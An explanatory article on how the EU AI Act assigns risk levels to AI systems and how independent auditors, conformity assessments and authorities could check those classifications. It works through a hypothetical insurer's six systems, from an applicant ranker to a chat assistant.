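# Independent Audits of the Risk Levels Organisations Assign to Their AI

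## What an AI risk level is and what it means to audit one

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act), in force since August 2024, ties a company's legal duties to the danger its AI products pose. The Act bans a few uses, sets heavy requirements for products it labels "high-risk", and places few requirements on most others. The company that makes a product usually decides which of these groups it belongs to. Independent audits of risk levels are a proposed check on that decision. An outside auditor would review the risk level an organisation has assigned to each of its AI products and report whether it is correct.

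A risk level is a claim, and the organisation making it saves money and effort when the level is low. The proposal responds to this conflict of interest. A high-risk label brings requirements for risk management, testing, technical documentation and a formal procedure before sale, none of which come with a minimal-risk label. The Netherlands Court of Audit encountered the conflict in *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024), when it asked 70 Dutch government organisations about their AI. They reported 433 systems and put most of them in the lowest category. Ewout Irrgang, the court's vice-president, said "there's an incentive to classify an AI system as minimal risk", since the organisation then avoids many of the requirements.

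A low risk level may well be correct for many of the Dutch systems, even if organisations have an incentive to assign one. About two-thirds of the systems mainly served internal work, such as turning speech into text, and had no direct effect on citizens or businesses. Still, the organisations admitted that they had never weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of their systems. One organisation, quoted in slides from the court (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2024), had marked simple tools "minimal" and advanced image and text processing "limited". It expected to change some of those labels "when we get round to the actual classification".

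### Systems, models and levels

The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the Act's definitions. In July 2026, a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act and postponed its high-risk rules. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the definitions relevant here did not change.

An AI system is a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A model is the trained component inside, such as a language model, and it does no particular job until somebody builds it into a system. Most of the Act's risk levels attach to systems. The same model can sit inside a recipe app and inside the software of a benefits office, and the two systems can carry different levels. (The most capable general-purpose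 models, those able to do a wide range of tasks, have a category of their own, for "systemic risk".)

A provider develops a system or model, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, even for free. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system in its work. One company can be both, because putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use.

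A risk level under the Act is mostly a legal category, even though the Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), the EU legislator and the Commission assess risk in the abstract and define the levels, and providers and deployers then work out where their own systems fall. That paper lists three levels (unacceptable, high and minimal). *Self-Service or Not?* (2026) lists four, because it treats chatbots and other systems with transparency duties towards users as a separate "limited" level. An auditor of a risk level therefore spends most of the time comparing facts about a system with the wording of a category. Some borderline cases also require an estimate of how likely significant harm is, which the auditor then has to assess.

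Classification means assigning a level and recording the reasons for it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the decision as the provider's own assessment, supervised by market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that check products already on the market. The decision depends heavily on the intended purpose, which is the use the provider states in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. The Dutch organisation with the provisional labels had levels but hardly any classification in this sense. An auditor there would have no reasoning to test and would have to classify the systems from scratch.

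An inventory is an organisation's full list of its AI systems and models, with the level given to each. Public registers are a poor substitute. Only 5% of the 433 Dutch systems appeared in the government's Algorithm Register. An auditor who works only from the inventory cannot find a system that is missing from it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "completeness problem" for the difficulty of confirming that an organisation has left out nothing material. The paper is concerned with developers of the most advanced AI, but a hospital or an insurer can also lose track of its software.

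### An insurer with six systems

A hypothetical insurer runs six AI systems. It built them itself or hired contractors to build them, and it operates all six under its own name, so it is both provider and deployer of each. The only part it bought ready-made is the language model underneath its chat assistant, and the company that sells that model is the model's provider.

| System | What it does | What an auditor would want to know early on |
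|---|---|---|
| Applicant ranker | Scores job applicants and puts them in order | What recruiters do with the order |
| CV formatter | Puts CVs into one layout | Whether it only rearranges text, or also drops, summarises or scores some of it |
| Life-insurance pricing model | Calculates premiums for life cover | Whether it assesses individual people |
| Motor-claims fraud detector | Flags suspicious claims | What happens to a claimant after a flag |
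| Face verification at an office door | Compares the face at the door with a stored image | Whether it confirms one claimed identity or searches a database for a match |
| Chat assistant | Answers questions and drafts text on any subject | Which uses the instructions and publicity permit or encourage |

The pricing tool is a system in the Act's terms because it does a job in the business, although actuaries would call it a model and it is labelled as one in the table. The ranker and the formatter may handle the same CVs in the same department and run on the same language model, but their risk levels depend on what each is for, which nobody can tell from the code.

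If the insurer had bought the applicant ranker from a software vendor that sells it under the vendor's name, the vendor would have set the risk level. The insurer would then have copied that level into its inventory, so an auditor would need documents from both companies.

### Is the level right, and does the system meet its duties?

For any of the six, an auditor can check whether the insurer put the system in the correct category, or whether the system meets the requirements of the category it is in. Brundage and colleagues use a definition of an audit that covers both checks. It describes a systematic and evidence-based process that gives assurance that stated information is accurate, that an organisation meets the applicable standards, or both. The risk level is the stated information, and the category's requirements are the standards.

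A system can do perfectly well on its duties and be at the wrong level. Suppose a company sells a writing assistant to schools and classifies it as an ordinary chatbot, whose main duty is to make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine. An auditor checks the duties. The notice is there, it is legible, it appears in every conversation, and the auditor writes a clean report. The terms of service forbid using the assistant to mark exams. The sales brochure, however, shows a teacher marking a pile of exam papers with it, and education is one of the sensitive areas on the Act's high-risk list. In the European Commission's draft guidelines, a line in the terms of service does not keep a system out of the high-risk level if the provider's examples or product positioning promote the excluded use. On that reading the intended purpose includes marking exams, and the assistant should have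 carried the high-risk requirements all along. Every test in the clean report was accurate, but the auditor had tested the wrong list of duties. (The guidelines are a draft and will not bind anyone even when final; only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.)

The nearest real example comes from New York City, where Local Law 144 requires employers to commission bias audits of automated hiring tools. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, could find only around 20 employers in the city that had completed and published an audit under the law. Among other problems, it criticised the law's "narrow and gameable definition" of the tools it covered. An employer that decided its tool fell outside the definition did not have to commission an audit, so no auditor reviewed the decision. The low count alone does not show how many employers decided wrongly. Some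 will have had no such tool, and others may have ignored the law, which the institute said regulators had little means of enforcing.

The insurer could also rate its CV formatter too high. It would then pass the duties audit, but it would have paid for precautions the law did not require. An audit of the level would catch this mistake too.

### Audits and other kinds of check

The word "audit" has many meanings in this field. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini complain in *Who Audits the Auditors?* that AI audits "remain poorly defined", which makes it hard to verify a company's claim that its product has been audited. A later definition by Raji and co-authors has gained some acceptance, and Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025) adopt it in *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*. Under this definition, an AI auditor checks a product or system against "a specific set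 of criteria", then reports the results and recommends changes. The report may go to the audited organisation, the public or another party, such as a regulator or a court.

That definition needs a small extension to cover risk levels, because the auditor examines a decision as well as a product. Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021) provide one in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, a paper about the draft Act, by allowing the subject of an audit to be a person, a unit of an organisation or a technical system. In an audit of the insurer's risk levels, the criteria are the Act's classification rules and the subject is how the insurer classified its six systems, including its reasons.

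An independent audit is an examination of this kind by someone outside the organisation who has no stake in the result. In an internal audit, the organisation's own staff carry out the examination. It may be thorough, but *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) notes that outsiders do not regard it as credible and independent, partly because organisations rarely share the results. In a customer audit, a buyer examines its supplier, usually under a contractual right. The buyer cares whether the product works, but may want a low risk level as much as the supplier does, because the Act also puts duties on deployers of high-risk systems.

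A technical evaluation measures properties of a model or system, such as how often the insurer's fraud detector flags honest claims. Its results can be used in an audit, but an error rate does not show what the provider intends the system to be used for. In certification, a body issues a certificate attesting that a product or management process meets a published standard. The body does not examine anything outside the certificate's stated scope.

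Conformity assessment is the Act's procedure for demonstrating that a high-risk system meets the high-risk requirements. Providers usually carry it out themselves, but sometimes outside assessors, called notified bodies, do it. It covers only whether the system meets these duties, and it starts after somebody has decided that the system is high-risk, so a provider that sets the level too low never begins it. Public authorities with legal powers carry out official inspections. A market surveillance authority can order changes or impose fines, whereas a private auditor can only report.

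Independent audits are scarce in the research literature. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews publications on system-level AI audits, checking for an independent auditor, adherence to a standard, and an evaluation of the system as a whole. Most of the audits it covers lack an external, independent auditor, and fewer than 5% refer to an established standard. More than 66% are concepts or proposals, so the figures reflect a young research field more than the work audit firms do for clients.

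### Whether a paid auditor is independent

Suppose the insurer hires an audit firm to check its six levels. The firm is outside the organisation, but it would like to be hired again next year. Berendt and colleagues report that some writers rule out any financial relationship between auditor and client, while others accept a paid auditor if someone manages the conflicts of interest.

Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, define "third-party audit" strictly, reserving it for auditors with no contractual relationship to the developer, such as researchers, journalists and regulators. They class consultancies working under contract as "second-party" auditors, who keep some independence but may serve their clients' interests, a danger the paper calls "audit washing". (Confusingly, quality managers use "second-party" for customer audits.) *Outsider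 Oversight* (2022) raises the same concern, criticising policy proposals for relying on internal audits that the targeted companies commission, carry out, pay for and control. The strict definition is hard to maintain. Hartmann and Berendt co-wrote both the 2024 paper and the 2025 one, but the later paper accepts accredited conformity assessment bodies, which ordinarily charge the companies they assess, as third parties, provided that no dependency compromises their impartiality.

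Brundage and colleagues would let private firms do the audits under safeguards. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and people moving between industry and audit jobs would have to observe a cooling-off period. They also want urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, and in this they concede much of the strict side's point.

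Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade an auditor's independence from 0 to 3 instead of treating it as a yes-or-no question. They designed the scale for audits of AI agents, but the part about who controls the auditor applies easily to audits of risk levels because it concerns people and money. If the insurer's recruitment department reviews its own rating of the applicant ranker, the grade is 0. A review by a second team in the same reporting line gets a 1. A review by an outside firm that the insurer pays gets a 2, which is where Ghanem and Al-Bander place most third-party algorithm audits today. Grade 3 requires that someone other than the insurer appoint and pay the auditor, and that the auditor have enforceable rights of access.

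Ghanem and Al-Bander grade the evidence separately, by how hard it would be for the audited side to alter it, and the lowest grade sets the overall grade. Audits of risk levels have difficulty doing well on this test because the provider writes most of the documents that define a system's intended purpose. Even if a public authority appoints and pays the auditor, the auditor still depends on the insurer if they read only the insurer's account of what the applicant ranker is for. It would be harder for a provider to alter recruiters' descriptions of how they use the ranking, or old sales material that customers have kept.

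## How the EU AI Act assigns risk levels and who checks them

A provider assigns a risk level by working through a series of legal tests before the system goes on the market or into use. It first checks whether the product meets the Act's definition of an AI system, which excludes much software, including some that makes automated decisions. It then checks whether the system involves a banned practice, is high-risk under Article 6, or triggers transparency duties. If none of these applies, the provider has almost no obligations under the Act for that system.

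### Banned practices

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, scraping the internet for faces to build a recognition database, and reading people's emotions at work or school. If the insurer also used its office door to detect whether employees arrived in a bad mood, that would probably fall under the ban on emotion recognition, and documenting it would not make it lawful.

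The ninth ban has applied only since 2 December 2026. It covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the formal name of the Digital Omnibus on AI, extends this ban beyond products built for the purpose. It also bans an ordinary image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatably produce such material and the provider has not put adequate safeguards in place. An auditor could not tell from the instructions for use whether a generator is banned, and would have to test its safeguards.

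### Products and their safety components

Article 6(1) covers AI in physical products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Annex I of the Act lists those laws. An AI system is high-risk under this rule if it meets two conditions. First, the system must itself be such a product, or its provider must intend it as a safety component of one. Second, the product must be of a kind that an outside body has to assess before sale.

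The Omnibus changed what counts as a safety component. Under the old definition, a component qualified if its failure would endanger people or property, or if it fulfilled a "safety function", a term the Act did not explain. The European Parliament and Council feared that this vagueness would make more systems high-risk than the danger justified. A component now has a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. A new paragraph 1a excludes AI used solely for things like user assistance, efficiency, convenience or quality control, with no bearing on safety. Under paragraph 1b, however, such a system is still a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

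Suppose a lift manufacturer adds AI that learns when people arrive and sends the cars to the busiest floors. This is a convenience, so under paragraph 1a the software is not a safety component. But if a fault in it could move a car while its doors are open, paragraph 1b makes it one. The risk level then depends on an engineer's analysis of what can go wrong, not on the manufacturer's stated purpose. The change may narrow the category less than its drafters hoped, because software that could fail dangerously still falls within it.

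The manufacturer also cannot take its definition of "safety component" from the lift rules. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, the Commission treats the term as having its own meaning in the AI Act, regardless of how product laws define it.

Under a third new paragraph, 1c, AI in a product no longer becomes high-risk by this route if the product needs an outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. The Omnibus also moved machinery to a separate part of Annex I. The AI requirements for machinery will come from machinery law, not directly from the AI Act, and the Commission has to write them in time for August 2028.

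### The list of sensitive uses

None of the insurer's six systems is a product of this kind, so for them the important rule is Article 6(2), which refers to a list of uses in Annex III. The list covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
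- justice and democratic processes

Annex III lists particular uses within each of these areas, so working in one of them does not by itself make a system high-risk. The European Commission stresses in its draft guidelines that the list is exhaustive. In employment, for example, it includes software that selects job applicants but not software that plans the staff canteen's menu. The only insurance use listed is risk assessment and pricing for individual people in life and health insurance.

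According to the Commission, a provider cannot take a system off the list by having a human make the final decision, because human involvement does not change the system's purpose. A provider also cannot avoid the list by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts, because the Commission treats components that together materially influence a decision about a person as one system. It applies the same reasoning to AI agents that coordinate their actions. However, a listed use that concerns "natural persons" (human beings) does not cover a tool that assesses only companies' balance sheets.

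The Commission must review the list every year and can add, modify or remove uses if certain conditions hold. A risk level that a provider assigned correctly could therefore be out of date a year later, even if the system hasn't changed.

### The exemption and the rule on profiling

A system on the Annex III list can be exempt from the high-risk level under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider has to show that the system meets one of four conditions, and the Commission's draft guidelines give examples of each.

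| Condition | An example that could qualify | What would go too far |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring or ranking them, or marking some as more useful |
| Improving the result of finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed document | Producing a substantially different answer |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Comparing officials' completed eligibility checks with earlier ones | Proposing the outcome of a live case |
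| Preparatory task | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits decision | Recommending how to decide the case |

A provider may claim the exemption if its system meets any one of the conditions, even if some risk remains, because the Commission does not want a separate assessment of whether that risk is significant. The Commission does want the conditions read narrowly, and in light of a general test that the system should not materially influence the outcome of a decision. That test leaves the most room for disagreement. A tool that gathers background law for a benefits officer clearly prepares a decision, while one that recommends refusal clearly influences it. A tool that summarises the applicant's file falls between the two, and whether it materially influences the decision depends largely on what the summary leaves out.

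Human involvement matters here, although it does not affect whether a use is on the list. It can help to show that a task is only procedural or preparatory. For the condition on patterns in past decisions, the Commission expects the human review to be "meaningful and comprehensive", which would rule out an official who clicks through the alerts without examining them.

A system on the list that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets a condition for exemption. The Act uses the definition of profiling from data protection law, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, health, reliability or likely behaviour. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, since it involves no prediction or judgement. The people profiled need not be the ones the decision is about. The European Commission gives the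 example of a system that looks for departures from a company's past hiring decisions. This could qualify as detecting patterns, but the system also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so it profiles them and cannot be exempt. Since so many uses on the list consist of judging individuals, the rule probably excludes a large share of the systems whose providers would most like to be exempt.

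### Transparency duties and everything else

Article 50 contains the transparency duties. Besides the notice that chatbots must carry, it requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output as artificial. These duties can also apply to high-risk systems, so the "limited" level means that a system has transparency duties but no heavier ones.

All remaining systems are in the minimal level. Their providers must still take measures to support AI literacy among their staff. The Omnibus softened this duty, so providers need not guarantee that any employee reaches a particular standard.

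### What a provider has to record

A provider that claims the Article 6(3) exemption has to document its assessment before the system goes on the market or into service. Article 6(4) obliges it to hand that document to national authorities if they ask. Article 49(2) also requires it to register itself and the system in an EU database, most of which is open to the public. (Entries about policing, migration and border control go into a closed section.)

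The Commission's original Omnibus proposal, from November 2025, would have deleted the registration duty and left only the assessment in the provider's own files. The European Parliament and Council kept the duty, calling it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but shortened the form. A provider must still describe the system's intended purpose and name the condition it relies on. It no longer has to summarise its grounds or list the countries where the system is available.

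The summary of grounds was the most useful part for an outsider checking the risk level. A journalist or a rejected applicant will be able to look up a recruitment tool and see that its provider relies on the "narrow procedural task" condition, but not why the provider thinks the task is narrow. Only an authority can demand the reasoning, so an independent auditor would have to ask the provider for it.

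A provider that decides its system is not on the Annex III list has even less to do. Article 6(4) applies to systems "referred to in Annex III", so this provider does not have to write an assessment, and Article 49(2) does not require it to register. The same product can sometimes be described either way. The maker of a CV tool might say that it is a recruitment system with a narrow procedural task, or that it is just document software, not involved in selecting people. The second view spares the maker the paperwork and leaves authorities without the public entry they could question under the first.

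The gap exists for a sensible reason. A duty to register every system off the list would cover thousands of spam filters and spelling checkers, and the Act's drafters wanted to spare most systems that burden. But as a result, a wrongly claimed exemption is much easier to find than a system whose provider never acknowledged that the list applied.

### Reclassification and fines

Public authorities can later correct the risk level a provider has assigned. Under Article 80, a market surveillance authority that has sufficient reason to think a provider wrongly claimed the exemption must evaluate the system. If it finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to meet the high-risk requirements by a set deadline. The authority can use the EU database to choose which systems to check.

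Article 80 provides for fines if the provider misses the deadline or if it misclassified the system to get around the requirements. A provider that made an honest mistake and corrects it in time therefore faces no fine under Article 80, though an authority might still try to penalise it for having sold a high-risk system without meeting the duties. The maximum fine for breaching most provider duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies and, since the Omnibus, somewhat larger mid-sized ones, it is whichever is lower. Giving an authority incorrect or misleading information can cost up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, which gives an exempt provider some reason to keep an accurate file.

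Article 80 covers exemptions and does not mention systems that a provider has left off the list. An authority can still use its general powers to investigate those systems, and anyone who suspects a breach can complain to it, but someone has to notice the system first.

The authority that checks a system's risk level depends on the system and its provider. The national financial supervisor would normally check the insurer's life-insurance pricing, because the Act puts it in charge of AI directly connected with financial services. The applicant ranker has no such connection, so a different authority would probably check it. Since the Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office has had sole charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a developer's chatbot. The European Parliament and Council also let the AI Office appoint independent external experts and auditors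 to help it monitor those systems, and let it fine their providers for any breach of the Act. National authorities work from a narrower list of fineable duties, which leaves out the registration of exempt systems. For breaches outside that list, they depend on whatever penalties their own country has set.

### The Commission's draft guidelines

Article 6(5) required the European Commission to publish guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems by 2 February 2026. The Commission published a draft on 19 May. The AI Act Service Desk's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives 23 July as the end of the public consultation. According to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year, but there was no report of one by early December. Secure Privacy expects authorities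 to start from the Commission's reading even though it is not law, so a provider that departs from it would be wise to document its reasons well.

Paragraph 13 leaves the assessment to the provider, under official supervision. A provider in doubt can ask the authorities or the Commission's service desk. The paragraph gives no role to an independent assessor.

Paragraph 12, which covers systems with many uses, such as general-purpose assistants, could affect far more products. If a provider's instructions, contracts and advertising present such a system as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would deem its intended purpose to include those uses, making the system high-risk. This applies in particular where the high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do. A capable assistant can rank job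 applicants or mark essays if asked, so a provider that says nothing about such uses risks having its assistant classified as high-risk.

A provider could object that this stretches the Act. The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider specifies, and a company that never mentioned recruitment has hardly specified it. Two paragraphs earlier, the Commission itself distinguishes intended use from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The two passages are compatible only if a use the provider did not exclude counts as intended rather than as misuse. There is a good practical argument for reading the Act that way. Otherwise, the provider with the vaguest description would get the lowest risk level, while a competitor that honestly described its recruitment features would carry all the duties. But the Court of Justice has not considered this argument.

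If paragraph 12 survives into the final version, general-purpose providers will have to exclude high-risk uses clearly, and in the same terms everywhere, or accept the high-risk level. Most will presumably exclude them. Responsibility can then pass to the customer, because under Article 25 a company that changes the intended purpose of a system from one that is not high-risk to one that is becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must normally help it with documents and technical access, but the Omnibus text removes this obligation if the original provider clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. An auditor may therefore have very little documentation for a system that has become high-risk.

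### General-purpose models

The Act classifies general-purpose models by their capabilities rather than their intended use, because each model has many uses. A model poses "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can change that threshold.

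A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will reach the threshold. It may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite the computation used to train it, but Article 52 lets the Commission reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model as posing a systemic risk on its own initiative, or after a warning from its scientific panel of independent experts, even if the training used fewer than 10^25 operations. A provider that disagrees can ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission publishes a list of the models it has classified in this way.

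A public authority therefore receives the claim from the start and can overrule it, whereas the provider of a recruitment tool hears from an authority only if someone becomes suspicious. This is possible because there are few models, and no authority could decide the level of every AI system in Europe this way.

Even here, the underlying fact comes from the provider, the only party that knows precisely how much computation it used. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders from three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. The groups complain that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' self-declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computation and test results.

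### Levels for the insurer's six systems

The table gives the most likely risk level for each of the hypothetical insurer's systems and how much room a competent auditor has to disagree.

| System | Likely level | Reason | Room for dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant ranker | High-risk | Recruitment is on the list, and scoring applicants is profiling | Little |
| CV formatter | Not high-risk, by exemption | Narrow procedural task | A lot |
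| Life-insurance pricing model | High-risk | Life-insurance pricing is on the list | Some |
| Motor-claims fraud detector | Minimal | Not on the list | Little, if it sticks to motor claims |
| Face verification at an office door | Minimal | The list excludes one-to-one verification | Some |
| Chat assistant | Limited | Users must know it is a machine | A lot |

The insurer's applicant ranker is high-risk even if recruiters read every CV and treat the order as a suggestion. Human involvement does not take it off the high-risk list, and the exemption does not apply because the system profiles applicants.

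The CV formatter is harder to classify. If it only rearranges text, its task is very narrow, and the insurer can document that and register the system. If it also shortens long CVs, someone has to judge whether the missing lines could affect who gets an interview. The Commission would allow the exemption only if the formatter is separable from the high-risk system and does not feed it outputs that materially influence individual cases. The same code might therefore qualify when it prepares CVs for human readers but not when it prepares them for the ranker. The insurer could also conclude that the formatter is only document software and not on the list, in which case the insurer would register nothing.

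The dispute over the life-insurance pricing model is about whether it is AI. Actuaries have long set premiums with statistical formulas, some of which may not "infer" anything in the Act's sense. Hadjistyllis (2026), in *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*, a summary for the European actuaries' association, expects the Commission to decide in its guidelines whether life and health pricing models are covered. If the insurer's model counts as AI and calculates premiums for individual customers, it is high-risk, and a tool that evaluates people's health or habits is unlikely to be exempt.

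Motor insurance is much easier to classify. *EU AI Act insurance pricing what you need to know* (2026), a guide from the insurance-pricing blog Burning Cost, explains that the only kinds of insurance on the list are life and health. The fraud detector may well profile claimants, but the profiling rule applies only to systems on the list. Its level would be minimal even though a wrong flag could delay the money someone needs to replace a car, because the Act assigns levels by category of use. The level could change if the insurer used the same tool for life insurance. *High risk AI in financial services*, by the law firm William Fry, notes that the draft guidelines contain a fraud-detection exclusion for credit scoring but none for life and health insurance. A life-insurance pricing system with built-in fraud detection stays high-risk, unless the fraud detection is in fact a separate system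 with its own purpose.

The office door system is in the minimal level as long as it only confirms that an employee is the person on the card. If it searches a database to find out who is there, it identifies people, and the Annex III list includes "remote" biometric identification. The Act defines this as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. That covers a camera that picks out an employee in the corridor, but arguably not one that an employee walks up to and looks into. The distinction matters to the insurer because biometrics is the only area of Annex III where Article 43 can require an outside assessor.

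The chat assistant's level depends on paragraph 12. The assistant answers questions on any subject, and if the insurer's instructions present it that way without excluding recruitment, life-insurance pricing and the other listed uses, it would be high-risk under the Commission's reading. Carefully excluding those uses would keep it at the limited level, provided the insurer's own training slides do not show a manager using it to compare candidates. The vendor is responsible for any systemic risk from its underlying language model, and that risk does not raise the assistant's level.

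### When the levels take effect

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025, updated October 2026) gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. Until December 2027 no provider has to apply the Article 6(3) exemption, so there are no binding exemption claims to study and no reclassifications under Article 80.

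The later date also increases the number of systems exempt from the duties. Under Article 111, the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market or in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) The European Parliament and Council clarified that a provider can keep selling new units of the same type and model under this exemption, as long as the design stays the same. If the insurer's applicant ranker is in service by November 2027 and nobody alters it significantly, it can keep ranking applicants without meeting the high-risk requirements. An auditor checking the insurer's inventory in 2028 would therefore need to know when each high-risk system entered service and what the insurer has changed since.

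## How conformity assessment works and where outside assessors take part

A provider that has classified a system as high-risk must complete a conformity assessment before selling the system or putting it into service. Notified bodies, the Act's outside assessors, take part mainly when the system is biometric or is part of a product with its own safety law, such as a lift or a medical device.

### The product-safety model

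The Act borrows this procedure from the rules the EU has long applied to toys, lifts and gas boilers. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, describe the pattern those rules share, called the New Legislative Framework. (All four authors work at Germany's national accreditation body, but they write in their own names.)

An EU law states what a product must achieve, usually in broad terms, and European standards organisations write technical standards that supply the detail. A manufacturer may meet the law without following a standard. But once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Either the manufacturer or a notified body checks the product. The manufacturer then signs a declaration that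 the product complies, attaches the CE mark and can sell it anywhere in the EU.

For each kind of product, EU lawmakers choose from eight checking procedures, called modules A to H. In module A, the manufacturer does all the checking. In H1, a stricter variant of module H, a notified body approves the manufacturer's quality system and also examines the product's design. The Commission's handbook on product rules advises lawmakers to pick the least onerous procedure that suits the product and its hazards. Self-assessment is therefore a normal part of the framework rather than an exception made for AI companies.

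In the AI Act, the requirements cover risk management, training data, technical documentation, automatic logs, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The harmonised standards for these requirements are late. If the standards don't arrive or prove inadequate, the Commission can write "common specifications", which create the same presumption of conformity.

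Where the Act requires an outside check, only a notified body can do it. The German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Notification* that a national authority has to verify and designate an assessor, then inform the Commission and the other member states. A provider could hire an ordinary audit firm to review the same documents, but the firm's report would not replace a notified body's certificate.

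### Which systems need an outside assessor

Article 43 settles who does the checking. The table follows the amended text as marked up by Osborne Clarke.

| Kind of system | Procedure | Outside assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics (Annex III, points 2 to 8) | Internal control (Annex VI) | None |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | Annex VI or Annex VII, as the provider prefers | Optional |
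| All other biometrics on the list | Annex VII | Notified body |
| AI in products under Section A of Annex I, such as toys, lifts and medical devices | The product law's own procedure, plus parts of Annex VII | Usually a notified body |
| AI in products under Section B of Annex I, such as cars, aircraft and machinery | Whatever the product law will require once it includes AI rules | Depends on that law |
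| Anything that is not high-risk | None | None |

Seven of the eight areas on the Annex III list are in the top row. They include recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring, welfare eligibility, asylum applications and tools for judges. An assessor could not even obtain designation for this work at present. The European Parliament and Council added an Annex XIV to the Act, listing the kinds of system an assessor can apply to cover, and it contains only Section A products and three kinds of biometric system. (Article 43(6) lets the Commission extend the notified-body procedure to the other areas later.)

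The three kinds of biometric system are remote identification, sorting people by sensitive characteristics, and emotion recognition where the Act does not ban it. A provider may assess such a system itself only if the provider has applied harmonised standards or common specifications in full. If none exist, or if the provider has applied only part of them, it needs a notified body, which it can normally choose. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

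Oddly, this condition makes the need for an outside assessor depend on the state of the standards, not on how dangerous the system is. Until standards exist, every provider of a remote face-identification system needs a notified body. Once they exist, a provider that applies them can assess the same system itself, and it also judges whether it has applied them in full.

The Omnibus set a different procedure for systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises, such as a biometric system that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. If one of these systems needs an outside assessment, the Commission assigns it to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. The provider still pays for the assessment but no longer chooses the assessor.

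### What the provider checks on its own

Annex VI is very short. The hypothetical insurer would follow it for its applicant ranker, in three steps:

1. It verifies that its quality management system meets the requirements of Article 17.
2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the ranker meets the high-risk requirements.
3. It verifies that the way it designed and developed the ranker, and the way it monitors the ranker in use, are consistent with that documentation.

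*Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025), a guide from the Future of Privacy Forum and the software company OneTrust, describes the quality management system as a set of written policies and procedures covering design, testing, data handling, risk management, incident reporting and record-keeping. The system also sets out which managers and staff are responsible for each area. Small companies may meet some of these requirements in a simplified way.

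The technical documentation describes the ranker's intended purpose, its main design choices and the assumptions behind them, the origin of its training data, and how well it performs for particular groups of people. It also includes test reports, which the people responsible must date and sign.

If the insurer is satisfied, it signs an EU declaration of conformity, which it must keep for ten years. It then adds a CE mark, digital if necessary, and registers the ranker in the EU database. It has to send the technical documentation only if an authority asks for it. When a notified body has taken part in an assessment, that body's identification number follows the CE mark, so a buyer who sees no number can conclude that the provider did the assessment itself.

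Annex VI does not require the people who check a system to be independent of the people who built it. A careful insurer would use a separate team, but in a start-up the same engineer might write the documentation and approve it. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, both arrangements would count as internal review, with a grade of 0 or 1.

### What a notified body examines

A company that sells a system for identifying faces in a crowd must use Annex VII if there are no standards for the company to apply. Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the company's quality management system and the system's technical documentation.

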